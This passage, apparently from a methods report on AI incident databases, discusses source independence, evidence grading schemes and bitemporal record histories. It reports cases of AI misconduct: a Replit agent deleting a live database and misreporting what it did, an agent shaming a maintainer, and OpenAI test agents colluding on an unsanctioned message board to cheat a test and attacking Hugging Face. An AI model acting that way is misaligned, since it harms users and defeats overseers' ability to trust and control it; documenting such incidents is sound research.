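AIID did better on the same question, but only six of its 12 matches for 2025 were individual cases. Three were safety tests and three were composite stories. Under the current guide, tests without consequences and general patterns normally belong in a separate category called "issues". The small number of matches doesn't mean that the harm is rare. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 4 million conversations in 2025 fit their description, almost none of which became news.

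Social media posts also need to be checked for duplicates. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected posts on X in which users showed AI systems apparently deceiving them or defying instructions. A language model judged 895 of the posts to contain clear evidence of this behavior. To find duplicates, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. They also reviewed 14 viral incidents by hand. This left 698 incidents, so more than a fifth of the posts were repeats. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss duplicates or merge separate events.

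Merging reports of the same incident corrects the incident count, but the evidence can still seem stronger than it is, because 58 reports on one page look like 58 independent confirmations.

Sources can also be dependent when none has copied another, since reporters may attend the same press conference or share a political outlook. Ackerman and Pinson (2016) faced this problem when they built a dataset on terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. They point out in *Speaking Truth to Sources* that using several sources does not remove bias if the sources all lean the same way. ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023), which explains how that conflict database chooses its sources, answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether more sources make data more reliable.

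A whole database can also depend heavily on a few publishers. Among AIR's records of generative AI agents that acted themselves, 24% involved real harm. That figure rose to 31% when Kumar and colleagues left out records from the largest source, one researcher's website, and to 40% when they left out the ten largest sources.

### What an independent source is worth

An example with made-up numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose an editor starts at even odds that an AI system was in use at the time of an accident. Suppose also that a reporter who looks into such cases says "yes" 80% of the time when the system was in use and 20% of the time when it was not. A "yes" is then four times as likely if the system was in use than if it was not, so it multiplies the editor's odds by 4, as a positive result did in the example from Nissen and colleagues.

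If three reporters investigate independently and all say "yes", the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If all three articles copy one wire story, the second and third would say "yes" whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. If only two of the three share an origin, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%.

Often the editor can't tell whether a later article is a copy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second reporter just repeated the first and a 50% chance that they investigated. If the claim is true, the probability that the second article supports it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second article therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 instead of 4. A third such article multiplies them by 1.5 again, so the odds that the claim is true become 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 to 1, or 90%.

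| Chance that each later article copies the first | Odds after three articles | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| 25% | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 75% | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a modest suspicion of copying makes multiple articles much weaker evidence. A 25% chance of copying lowers the odds from 64:1 to 18:1. At 50%, it takes eight articles to provide as much evidence as three independent ones.

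The mistake grows quickly with the number of articles. An editor who treated nine stories from one constable as independent would arrive at odds of 262,144 to 1, when the correct odds on the same assumptions are 4 to 1.

Editors don't know the true multiplier, and it differs between sources. It is close to 1 for a denial from a company that would deny responsibility either way. Even odds are also too high a starting point for an unlikely claim. With starting odds of 1 to 9, three independent reports raise the probability to 88%, but three copies of one report raise it only to 31%. Although the calculation can't give a record a precise probability, it gives editors a question to ask about every additional article: would the author have written the same thing if the claim were false?

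### What each kind of source can establish

A source may be excellent evidence for one claim in a record and nearly worthless for the next.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company admission | That the admitted event happened | The cause and the extent of the harm, if the company disputes them |
| Court complaint | Who sued whom, when and over what | Whether the allegations are true |
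| Regulator's finding | What the agency formally concluded | Anything it did not examine |
| Victim's account | What the person experienced and lost | Often, which system was involved and why it acted as it did |
| Social-media post | That someone made the claim in public | Whether the material is authentic and complete |
| AI-detector output | That a program rated the material as AI-generated | Whether it was, and who made it |

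A company's admission is good evidence because companies seldom have a reason to invent their own failures. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and Replit's chief executive confirmed it. AIID's editors may state an admitted event as fact, while keeping words like "allegedly" for a disputed cause or harm. But a company's statement can be right about one thing and wrong about another, as Tesla's apparently was about Autopilot and cruise control after the Spring crash. Most companies say nothing, and Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8% of new incidents have had a response from those responsible since AIID began collecting responses.

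An AI agent's account of what it did cannot replace an admission. Agents misreport their actions, as the Replit agent did, so Wang and colleagues judge harm by the state of the files and databases afterwards.

A court complaint gives one side's account. When a court or regulator formally finds a violation, AIID's editors may state the finding directly and name the body that made it. After a settlement without an admission, the conduct is still only alleged. Official sources also have weaknesses. Ackerman and Pinson note that some governments lack the resources to keep proper records of terrorism, that others hide or inflate it for political reasons, and that definitions differ between countries.

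Victims are often the first to describe an incident, and they sometimes leave good evidence. In one case from the study of posts on X, an AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming him. Shambaugh's account could establish the rejection and the attack, but he couldn't know what instructions the agent had received. Its owner later shared the instructions, which did not call for such an attack.

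Anyone can doctor a screenshot in a social-media post, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider public share links, which lead to a conversation on the chatbot company's own site, impossible to fake. Even a genuine transcript may mislead if the user prompted the behaviour or mistook an ordinary error for deception. The researchers instructed their scoring model to give such posts lower scores, but they accept that some false reports may remain.

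An AI detector's output is the weakest of the six. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-generated videos and 10% of genuine ones, and 50 of 1,000 disputed videos are AI-generated. It will flag 45 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 genuine ones, so about two thirds of the flagged videos are genuine. Atherton and McGregor warn that a detector's result alone may not justify stating as fact that AI made something. They suggest attributing the claim, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". Five newspapers quoting the same detector still count as one source.

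### Requiring two sources

A stricter repository could require two independent sources before accepting an incident. This rule would have kept the driverless car out of the records if the editors had counted constables, rather than newspapers, as sources. AIID, AIR and UCDP all accept a single source, and requiring a second would probably prevent many of the resulting errors.

It would also remove many real harms. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent wealthy countries and English-language reporting, and to miss harms that occur inside private organisations. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, perhaps only the applicant and the firm know, and the firm does not want to confirm it. In a country with one functioning newspaper, a second independent report may never appear.

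A two-source rule makes this imbalance worse. Suppose two countries each have 100 real AI harms and two independent newspapers. Each paper has an 80% chance of covering any given harm in the first country and a 20% chance in the second. A database that accepts one source would record about 96 harms in the first country and 36 in the second. If it required two sources, it would record about 64 and 4. The countries are equally dangerous, but the first would appear 16 times as dangerous under the two-source rule, compared with just under three times under the one-source rule.

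ACLED's practice suggests a more selective rule. Its researchers compare reports where they can but do not verify events themselves, according to ACLED's *How is information collected?* (2023). In remote areas they sometimes rely on armed groups, which may be the only regular source. They seek corroboration for these groups' large or unusual claims, because they would expect other sources to have noticed such events.

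A missing second source should count more heavily against a report when the event was more likely to be covered. Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 4 to 1, or 80%, after one report, and a local newspaper has printed nothing about it. If the newspaper would have covered a true event of this size 90% of the time, and would never have printed a false one, the lack of coverage cuts the odds to 0.4 to 1, or 29%. If it would have covered the event only 10% of the time, the odds fall only to 3.6 to 1, or 78%. A missing second source should therefore count heavily against a report that a robotaxi killed five people in San Francisco, but only a little against a report that a rural welfare office wrongly cut off one family's benefits.

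Researchers can sometimes test a report that has only one witness. The reported cause of the Replit failure was a set of software tests that ran on the live database. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the failure offline, along with a control version that lacked only this cause. Current AI models wiped the data in about half of the runs where the tests shared the live database and in none of the 15 control runs. A reconstruction like this can show that the reported cause can produce the harm, but not that the event took place.

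The best alternative to the two-source rule is to admit single-source reports with a low evidence grade and leave them out of headline counts. Researchers can still find and follow up these incidents, and the published totals depend less on unconfirmed stories. A repository can also publish its results with and without the weaker records to show how much difference they make. Kumar and colleagues did this with their medium-confidence records, and the share of real harm only moved from 24% to 22%.

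This arrangement doesn't correct the imbalance between countries. In the example above, the headline counts would still be 64 and 4. But the database would also show 32 single-source records for each country, and in the second country those would be 32 of the 36 harms found. A reader who saw both numbers would have good reason to suspect thin press coverage there before concluding that its AI systems were safer.

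## Grading how well the evidence supports each claim

If a repository admits single-source reports and gives them a low evidence grade, its editors need to agree on what "low" means. Doctors, drug regulators and intelligence analysts have faced this problem, and researchers have tested several of their solutions. Raters often disagree, but written rules seem to help.

### Rating many studies together

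The most widely used system in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which reviewers use to rate their certainty in a body of research. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the GRADE developers' definition of certainty as the "extent of our confidence that the estimates of the effect are correct". In 2025 the medical journal BMJ published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven articles. The first, *Core GRADE 1* by Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, is an overview.

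Reviewers use three steps to rate the evidence about each outcome, such as deaths, as high, moderate, low or very low.

1. Set a starting level. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Other studies start at low, because the patients who got the treatment may have differed from the rest to begin with.

2. Consider rating down. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* lists five reasons: risk of bias (flaws in how researchers ran the studies), imprecision (too little data), inconsistency (studies that disagree), indirectness (studies of different patients or treatments from the ones in question) and publication bias (missing studies with unwelcome results).

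3. Consider rating up. This is for well-run studies without randomisation. If the treatment more than doubles or halves a risk, reviewers may go up one level, and if it changes the risk more than fivefold, they may go up two. They may also go up if larger doses have larger effects.

The thresholds in step 3 come from *Core GRADE 4* by Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025). Patients who get a treatment might be sicker or richer than others, but that difference alone is unlikely to double a risk and very unlikely to multiply it by five. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies going up one level.

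Two of the rules for handling bias would also help an incident editor. The first is to leave out weak evidence unless it dominates. Corticosteroids shortened hospital stays for pneumonia by one day in three well-run trials and by 4.4 days in six weaker ones. The reviewers used only the three good trials and did not rate down the certainty of the evidence. If the weak trials had dominated, then under Core GRADE the reviewers would have combined all nine and rated down.

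The second rule is to consider which way a bias would push the result. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew which patients were getting it, so they would have been inclined to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers saw no reason to lower their rating of the evidence. Similarly, a company's admission that its product failed is persuasive because the company would be inclined to deny it.

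GRADE leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review team that rated a study high-risk for a single serious flaw, another that required two and a third that required three. They also report that raters have shown low agreement when using RoB 2, a popular tool for judging bias in trials. Raters agree more on the final grades. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) had methodology students and members of the GRADE working group rate the same evidence, first by overall impression and then with GRADE's criteria. Agreement rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of these raters had helped develop GRADE, so busy volunteers might agree less.

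### Rating the source and the story separately

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An intelligence officer grades each piece of information with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the content's credibility.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
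| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The officer should choose the two ratings independently, because any source, reliable or not, can give a true or a false report. The constable in Spring might have earned a B for reliability, but that wouldn't have made his account of the empty driver's seat true.

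In practice, officers do not rate the source and the information independently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review studies going back to the 1960s, which found that people mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and seem to use the source's reputation to judge whether the story is true. If the number usually follows from the letter, it adds little information. Irwin and Mandel (2019) also criticised the labels as vague, since "usually reliable" can mean different success rates to different people. Most sources reportedly get a B2, which sounds positive but not overconfident.

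The people who receive the codes have trouble with them too. In a 1975 experiment by Samet, US army captains read reports with different codes and picked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They also gave each code a probability. In a third of the cases, a captain's probabilities contradicted his choice or did not favor either camp.

Mandel and colleagues (2023) asked intelligence analysts twice how likely the same information was to be accurate. Their two answers differed more when the ratings clashed, as in A5 or E1, than when they matched. Kelly and colleagues warn that the scoring formula may have exaggerated this difference, because it tends to give smaller errors for extreme answers, and matching ratings get the most extreme answers. In Kelly and colleagues' own study, only 62% of 74 professional analysts said they were familiar with the two scales.

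The code would also fit many AI incidents badly. A source needs a track record to get any letter from A to E, and someone who posts once about a chatbot has none. That person would get an F, which looks like a failing grade but only means that the source's reliability is unknown. A rating of 1 requires confirmation by independent sources, so an editor who mistook copied articles for independent ones would give the highest score to a claim that came from a single source.

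### Judging one suspected cause

Drug-safety assessors often have to decide whether a medicine harmed a particular patient. Many use a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), the Swedish centre that runs the WHO's international drug-monitoring programme. They consider whether the timing fits, whether a disease or another drug could explain the reaction, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and sometimes whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again.

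| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, and it responds plausibly to stopping the drug. The reaction is specific and well recognised, and it returns on restarting the drug if a test of this is necessary. |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient responds reasonably to stopping the drug. |
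| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the reaction. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible. |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or assessors are still examining them. |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it. |

Many databases would lump the last two categories together as "unknown". A claim about Autopilot's role in the Spring crash was conditional in April 2021, when the NTSB was still investigating, so an editor should return to it. A claim that a phone scammer used a cloned voice is probably unassessable if there is no recording and no suspect, and an editor can leave it alone.

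Words such as "reasonable" and "plausible" leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. Belhekar and colleagues (2014) assessed about 900 suspected reactions using both the WHO-UMC scale and the Naranjo algorithm, a questionnaire that awards points for answers to similar questions. Agreement between the two methods was about 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the choice of method often changes the answer, although the study compared methods rather than assessors.

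### Separating likelihood from confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for US intelligence analysts' reports. It separates how likely something is from how much confidence an analyst has in that judgment. For likelihood, analysts choose from seven terms with fixed ranges, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "likely" (55–80%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence depends on the quality and quantity of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

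For example, a person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. They might also assign a 50% chance to the claim that an unfamiliar company's chatbot gave dangerous advice, but only because they know nothing about the case. One good document could change the second estimate to 5% or 95%, while the first would stay at 50% until the coin was tossed.

Likelihood and confidence can't be completely independent, though. Kelly and colleagues point out that "99% likely, with low confidence" makes little sense, because an estimate of 99% leaves almost no room for error. Irwin and Mandel found that both analysts and non-experts treat the two as related, whatever the official advice.

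ICD 203 also has standards for good reasoning, which supervisors can use to check reports. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* tests how well the standards work for this purpose, using artificial problems that contain all the information needed to solve them. In a related experiment, fifteen trained raters scored 64 reports against a checklist based on the directive. Individual raters were unreliable, but averages across several raters were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three. This suggests that one person's score for a complicated report is worth little, though the experiment doesn't show whether readers understand the split between likelihood and confidence.

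### What AI repositories do now

AI incident repositories have three partial grading systems of their own. The most detailed is the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, an optional set of labels for AIID's records. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents it as a way to record what an AI system was for, how it worked and why it failed. An annotator marks each label "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning more likely than usual. The annotator also links the label to a passage in a report and explains the choice in a comment.

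In the first batch of 41 incidents, 48.7% of the labels were "known" and 51.3% were "potential", so even machine learning experts inferred about half of their labels. Paeth and colleagues add that editors can later upgrade or downgrade a label, and that users of the data can analyse the two kinds separately.

When reports don't describe the technology, annotators look at how they labeled earlier incidents with the same purpose. For example, they might infer the likely cause of a new translation error from the labels on older ones. This is a sensible way to guess, but an early mistake can spread, and the "potential" mark only partly accounts for that risk. Ten incidents with the same "potential" cause may partly reflect one annotator's original guess. The taxonomy also has no mark for a cause that later evidence rules out.

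Kumar and colleagues rate 457 AIR records as high-confidence and 30 as medium. There is no low level because the curators quarantine leads without a retrievable source. The rating depends on where the evidence came from and doesn't cover the AI system's causal role, which the curators flag separately. They flagged that role as debatable in 113 records, and since only 30 records are medium-confidence, at least 83 of those 113 must be high-confidence. A reader who saw only "high confidence" on one of these records could easily assume that the AI's causal role was well established.

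Nobody has measured how consistently two people would assign AIR's confidence levels. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first curator's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement rate. A high rate could also be misleading, because about 94% of AIR's records are rated high-confidence. Two people assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree on about 88% of records.

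AIID uses wording to show how well the evidence supports each claim. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to hedge when describing allegations, disputed claims and conduct in cases settled without an admission, and to state admitted events and official findings plainly.

These rules are easy to follow and need no extra fields, but they distinguish only two levels of support, hedged and plain. "Reportedly" can cover a constable's mistaken reconstruction, a company's self-serving account and a victim's careful one. The guide tells researchers to distinguish allegations, admissions, official findings, settlements and the editors' own inferences, but AIID has no dedicated field for these categories, so nobody can filter records by them. The guide also recommends titles that won't need replacing whenever a lawsuit or response develops. This saves work, but it gives editors a reason to leave "reportedly"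 in a title permanently instead of choosing wording that reflects the current evidence.

### Which parts suit an incident record

GRADE suits claims about patterns, such as "companion chatbots increase self-harm among teenagers", because many studies can address them, but it is a poor choice for claims about a single event. Under Core GRADE, a collection of cases with no comparison group starts at low certainty and almost always drops to very low. If AIID applied this to its records, nearly all of them would get the lowest grade.

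As an exception, Core GRADE treats some evidence of harm as strong even without a comparison group. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. Guyatt and colleagues consider this strong evidence because such injuries rarely occur by themselves over a month. Similarly, if logs show that an agent's account sent the command that deleted a database, an editor doesn't need to know how often databases get deleted in general. But car crashes, rejected loan applications and suicides all happen without AI, so the presence of an AI system is much weaker evidence that it caused the harm.

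The WHO-UMC scale is closest to what an incident editor has to decide, since it is about one event and one suspected cause. Each of its criteria has a rough equivalent:

- Timing: was the system running before the harm began?
- Other explanations: could a drunk driver or a faulty spreadsheet account for it?
- Stopping: did the wrongful benefit cuts end when the office switched the system off?
- Restarting: does the failure return when someone recreates the conditions, as it did in the reconstruction of the Replit deletion?

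The last two are weaker for AI than for drugs because a tablet stays the same from year to year, whereas an AI product can change substantially under the same brand name, as Atherton and McGregor warn. If a chatbot behaves well in a test six months after an incident, the company may have updated it since.

The Admiralty code's separate scales for source and claim don't seem worth copying, because people who use them tend to merge them. It is still right to judge the source and the claim separately, and an editor can do this by grading the claim and naming the source next to it. ICD 203's percentages would be hard to defend for a news story, but a record should still make clear whether its grade is likely to change.

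### A small scheme for claims

The following scheme combines these systems. No repository uses it, and it would need testing before anyone relied on it. An editor separately grades each of the five kinds of claim in a record, from whether the event happened to who was responsible.

| Grade | When to use it | How to word the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Established | An official finding, an admission against the speaker's own interest, or two independent sources with direct knowledge, and no good evidence against it | State it plainly |
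| Supported | One source with direct knowledge, plus a document, log or recording that fits | "Evidence indicates that ..." |
| Reported | One source's word, however many outlets repeat it | "According to [source], ..." |
| Contradicted | Better evidence points the other way | Say what the better evidence found |
| Unassessable | Too little usable evidence, and no realistic prospect of more | "It is not known whether ..." |

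The editor follows five rules.

1. If a claim falls between two positive grades, choose the weaker one.
2. If good sources conflict and neither is clearly better, leave the claim at "reported" and add a dispute flag.
3. If someone is gathering evidence that could change the grade, add the word "pending" and name the document to wait for. Remove it when the document arrives or the investigation closes.
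4. Never grade "AI caused the harm" above "AI was involved". Before grading it "supported" or "established", consider the timing, other explanations, and what happened with the system off or in a reconstruction.
5. Write one sentence of reasons that names the source.

Rule 3 adapts the WHO-UMC scale's "conditional" category. Under this rule, an editor in 2021 would have graded the claim about cruise control in Incident 337 "reported, pending" and named the NTSB's final report as the document to wait for. When the agency published the report in February 2023, a search for records pending an NTSB report would have returned the incident.

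Rule 5 comes from the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. A reader who disagrees with a grade can then tell whether they dispute the evidence or the rules.

### One incident, graded three times

Suppose that Norvale Power, an invented electricity company, uses an AI agent to handle unpaid accounts. In January a local newspaper reports that the agent wrongly disconnected about 400 homes overnight. Three customers from different streets, all with paid bills, tell the reporter that they lost power. An employee who doesn't want to be named says that the agent picked the wrong accounts and sent the orders without anyone's approval. A neighbour says that the disconnection put an elderly man in hospital with hypothermia. The energy regulator opens an investigation the next day.

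Two weeks later, the company admits that its agent sent mistaken disconnection orders to 212 homes. It says a contractor had given the agent a faulty list. It doesn't mention the approval process or the man in hospital.

The regulator publishes its findings in October. The agent disconnected 231 homes. The contractor's list was correct, but the agent misread a column of dates, and it made the same mistake when investigators gave it the list again. No employee had approved the orders, which broke the terms of the company's licence. The elderly man's boiler had failed, but his home had never lost power.

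| Claim | First report | Company statement | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes lost power by mistake | Established | Established | Established |
| An AI agent sent the orders | Reported, pending | Established | Established |
| The agent's own error caused the disconnections | Reported, pending | Reported, pending, disputed | Established |
| About 400 homes lost power | Reported, pending | Reported, pending, disputed | Contradicted: 231 homes |
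| The disconnection put a man in hospital | Reported, pending | Reported, pending | Contradicted: his boiler failed |
| The company let the agent act without approval | Reported, pending | Reported, pending | Established |

The first claim starts as "established" because three customers each knew firsthand that they had lost power. They couldn't know who or what had sent the orders, so only the employee's account supports the claim about the agent.

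The company's statement raises the grade of only one claim. Norvale had no reason to invent an error by its own agent, so its admission deserves full weight. It had an obvious reason to blame a contractor, so that accusation deserves little. The figure of 212 homes is credible as a minimum, because a company might understate the number but is unlikely to exaggerate it. An editor could therefore add the claim "at least 212 homes lost power" and grade it "established".

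After the regulator's report, no single grade would describe the record, because four of the original claims are established and two are contradicted. One of the contradicted claims is about hypothermia, and it would probably have attracted the most attention in January. If the regulator had never investigated, the dispute over the contractor's list would probably have stayed unresolved, and the editors would eventually have removed "pending" without changing the grade.

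### False precision, workload and readers

A grade can make a rough judgment look like a measurement. "Established" sounds final, although regulators make mistakes, and another team could reasonably draw the line between "supported" and "reported" elsewhere. Guyatt and colleagues face the same problem with bias, since nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to a wrong result. They advise reviewers to state their threshold and the reason for it, and a repository could do the same. Five verbal grades are less likely to mislead than a percentage or one of the Admiralty code's 36 combinations. Leaving grades out wouldn't avoid the problem, because an editor who chooses between "reportedly" and a plain statement is still grading the claim, but without showing readers how.

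Disagreement between editors is a more serious worry. The results for GRADE suggest that written criteria help, and the ICD 203 experiment suggests that one rater is often not enough. AIID has two incident editors, so it can't have three people grade everything. It could ask for a second opinion only on whether AI was involved and whether AI caused the harm, because whether a record belongs in the database depends most on these two claims.

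AIID has about 1,600 incidents, so giving each one five grades would mean 8,000 grades. At three minutes per grade, one editor would need 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, to grade them all. Grading only new incidents would be much more manageable. The 148 that AIID added between May and July 2026 would have needed 740 grades, which would have taken 37 hours, or about three hours a week. The three-minute figure is a guess, and it assumes that the editor has already traced the sources.

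Experience with earlier taxonomies is a reason to keep the grading scheme small. The first 41 incidents in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy had an average of 7.4 labels each. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators had covered 188 of more than 750 incidents by 2024. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the taxonomies AIID hosts covers the whole database. A repository that adopts grades should therefore start with new records and grade an old one when new evidence arrives or when many people cite it. It should mark the rest "not yet graded" so that nobody mistakes a missing grade for a bad one.

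Many readers will ignore the grades, and the captains in Samet's experiment show that even attentive readers can misread a code. GRADE addresses this by building the grade into the sentence. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate and "may reduce" it if low. If certainty is very low, they call the effects "very uncertain". The third column of the scheme above works the same way, so anyone who copies the sentence also copies the grade.

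This won't help people who shorten the sentence or only count records. Greenberg's study of citations showed how easily writers drop a "may" when they cite a claim. A repository can help some of these people by including each grade as a separate field in its downloads. If its headline counts also exclude records in which AI involvement is only "reported", a journalist who wants a single number will get the more cautious one without reading about grades.

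## Keeping a history of every record

Editors should change a grade when the evidence changes, but the new grade normally overwrites the old one. Someone who quoted a record accurately in April may then look careless in October. To prevent this, a repository must be able to show what each record contained on any past date and why it changed.

Even careful editors lose information by overwriting it. AIID has a record of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On September 2, the Japanese version of the page, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), had an editor's note that gave July 22 as the record's creation date. By November 24, the English page, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), had a longer and more useful note, but the creation date was gone. The loss is minor, but readers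 can see it only because copies of both pages exist.

### What to store

An outsider needs five things to reconstruct a record's past.

1. A permanent identifier. The number always refers to the same event, even if editors rewrite the title or withdraw the record. If two records turn out to describe one event, the retired number redirects to the surviving one.

2. Numbered versions. Every saved change creates a new version, and the old one stays readable.

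3. An author, a time and a reason for each change. Comparing two versions of Incident 337 could show that someone had deleted "cruise control" from the title. Only a stated reason could show whether the editor had read the NTSB's report or received a complaint from Tesla.

4. Saved copies of the sources, as they were when the editor read them.

5. Dated snapshots of the whole database. These answer questions about totals, such as how many incidents named a certain company in March.

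Bayanat, a database system for documenting human rights violations, already does much of this. It logs the author, time and comment for each update. It also saves a full copy of the item each time, so users can compare any two consecutive versions side by side.

Storage is cheap. If each of AIID's roughly 1,600 incidents had 20 versions of 5 kilobytes each, the whole history would take up 160 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The reasons cost more, because an editor has to write them. Software can refuse to save a change without a reason, but busy people will then type "update". A short menu would probably work better, with options for new evidence, an editor's mistake, a new category rule and a change of wording. It would also stop readers from misinterpreting large clean-ups, since an editor who moves 200 old incidents into a new category has not discovered 200 errors. (Which changes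 count as corrections or withdrawals is a separate question.)

### Two clocks

A version history shows when the database changed, which can be long after the events it describes. Database designers therefore give each claim two date ranges. The "valid time" is when the claim was true in the world, and the "transaction time" is when the database contained it. Storing both is called bitemporal storage, and SQL, the standard language for databases, has included features for it since 2011.

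The Hugging Face break-in shows why a record needs more than one kind of date. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that had been active "over a weekend". The company did not know which model the system used. OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agents were its own. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. AIID's editor inferred July 11, the Saturday before Hugging Face's announcement. AIM's record, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), gives July 11 to 13.

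The dates given for the incident then changed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that by mid-August, Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 agent actions from July 9 to 13.

The reported number of agents changed much more. On August 26, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of the researchers were from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one was from the safety organisation Redwood Research. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13 to help each other cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington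 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Suppose an editor had entered each of these claims on the day it became public, and learned of the revised dates from Dubach's article on August 16. Part of the record would now look like this.

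| Claim | Value | True in the world | In the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Unidentified AI agents | July 11–12 | July 16 to July 21 |
| Attacker | OpenAI's test agents | July 11–12 | July 21 to August 16 |
| Attacker | OpenAI's test agents | July 9–13 | August 16 onward |
| Number of agents in the attack | About 700 | July 7–13 | August 26 onward |
| Motive | Cheating on a test, according to investigators | July 7–13 | August 26 onward |
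| Lawsuit by California | Pending | November 16 onward | November 16 onward |

OpenAI defined July 7–13 as the period relevant to the incident, so that range is wider than the one Hugging Face found in its own logs. Further columns would give the source, the editor and the reason for each row.

The editor never deletes a row. When a claim changes, the editor fills in the date on which the old row stopped being current and adds a new one. A user can then ask what the database contained on August 1 about who was attacking Hugging Face on July 9:

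```sql
SELECT value FROM claims
WHERE claim = 'Attacker'
  AND true_from <= '2026-07-09' AND true_to  >= '2026-07-09'
  AND entered   <= '2026-08-01' AND replaced >  '2026-08-01';
```

Rows that are still current have a date in the distant future in the "replaced" field. The query returns nothing, because on August 1 the database listed July 11 as the start of the attack. If the user changes both August dates to December 1, the answer is "OpenAI's test agents". If they ask about July 11 as the database stood on July 18, they get "Unidentified AI agents". All three answers are correct, but a database that kept only the latest row could give just one of them.

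The distinction matters in the lawsuit because whether an attack was foreseeable depends on what people knew beforehand. Atherton and McGregor warn AIID's editors about hindsight bias, the tendency to project later knowledge backwards, and tell them to distinguish what was known at each stage. AIID's record includes a New York Times story about two employees who warned OpenAI's top executives about security months before the attack, but the September copy of the record did not yet include it. The warning therefore needs two dates, one before July for when the employees gave it and one in the fall for when it entered the record. With only one date, a reader might conclude that the public knew about the warning in spring, or that the employees spoke up only after the attack.

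Companies and the public also learn things at different times. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the attack had affected it, and realised only on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. An editor can record this without adding a third kind of date, by entering "OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face" as a separate claim, true from July 20, whenever the evidence appears.

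Even a database with two incident editors could keep both kinds of dates, because software can automatically record when each change was made. The editors would need to add only the dates on which a claim was true, and only for claims where the timing matters.

### What AIID's record of the break-in shows

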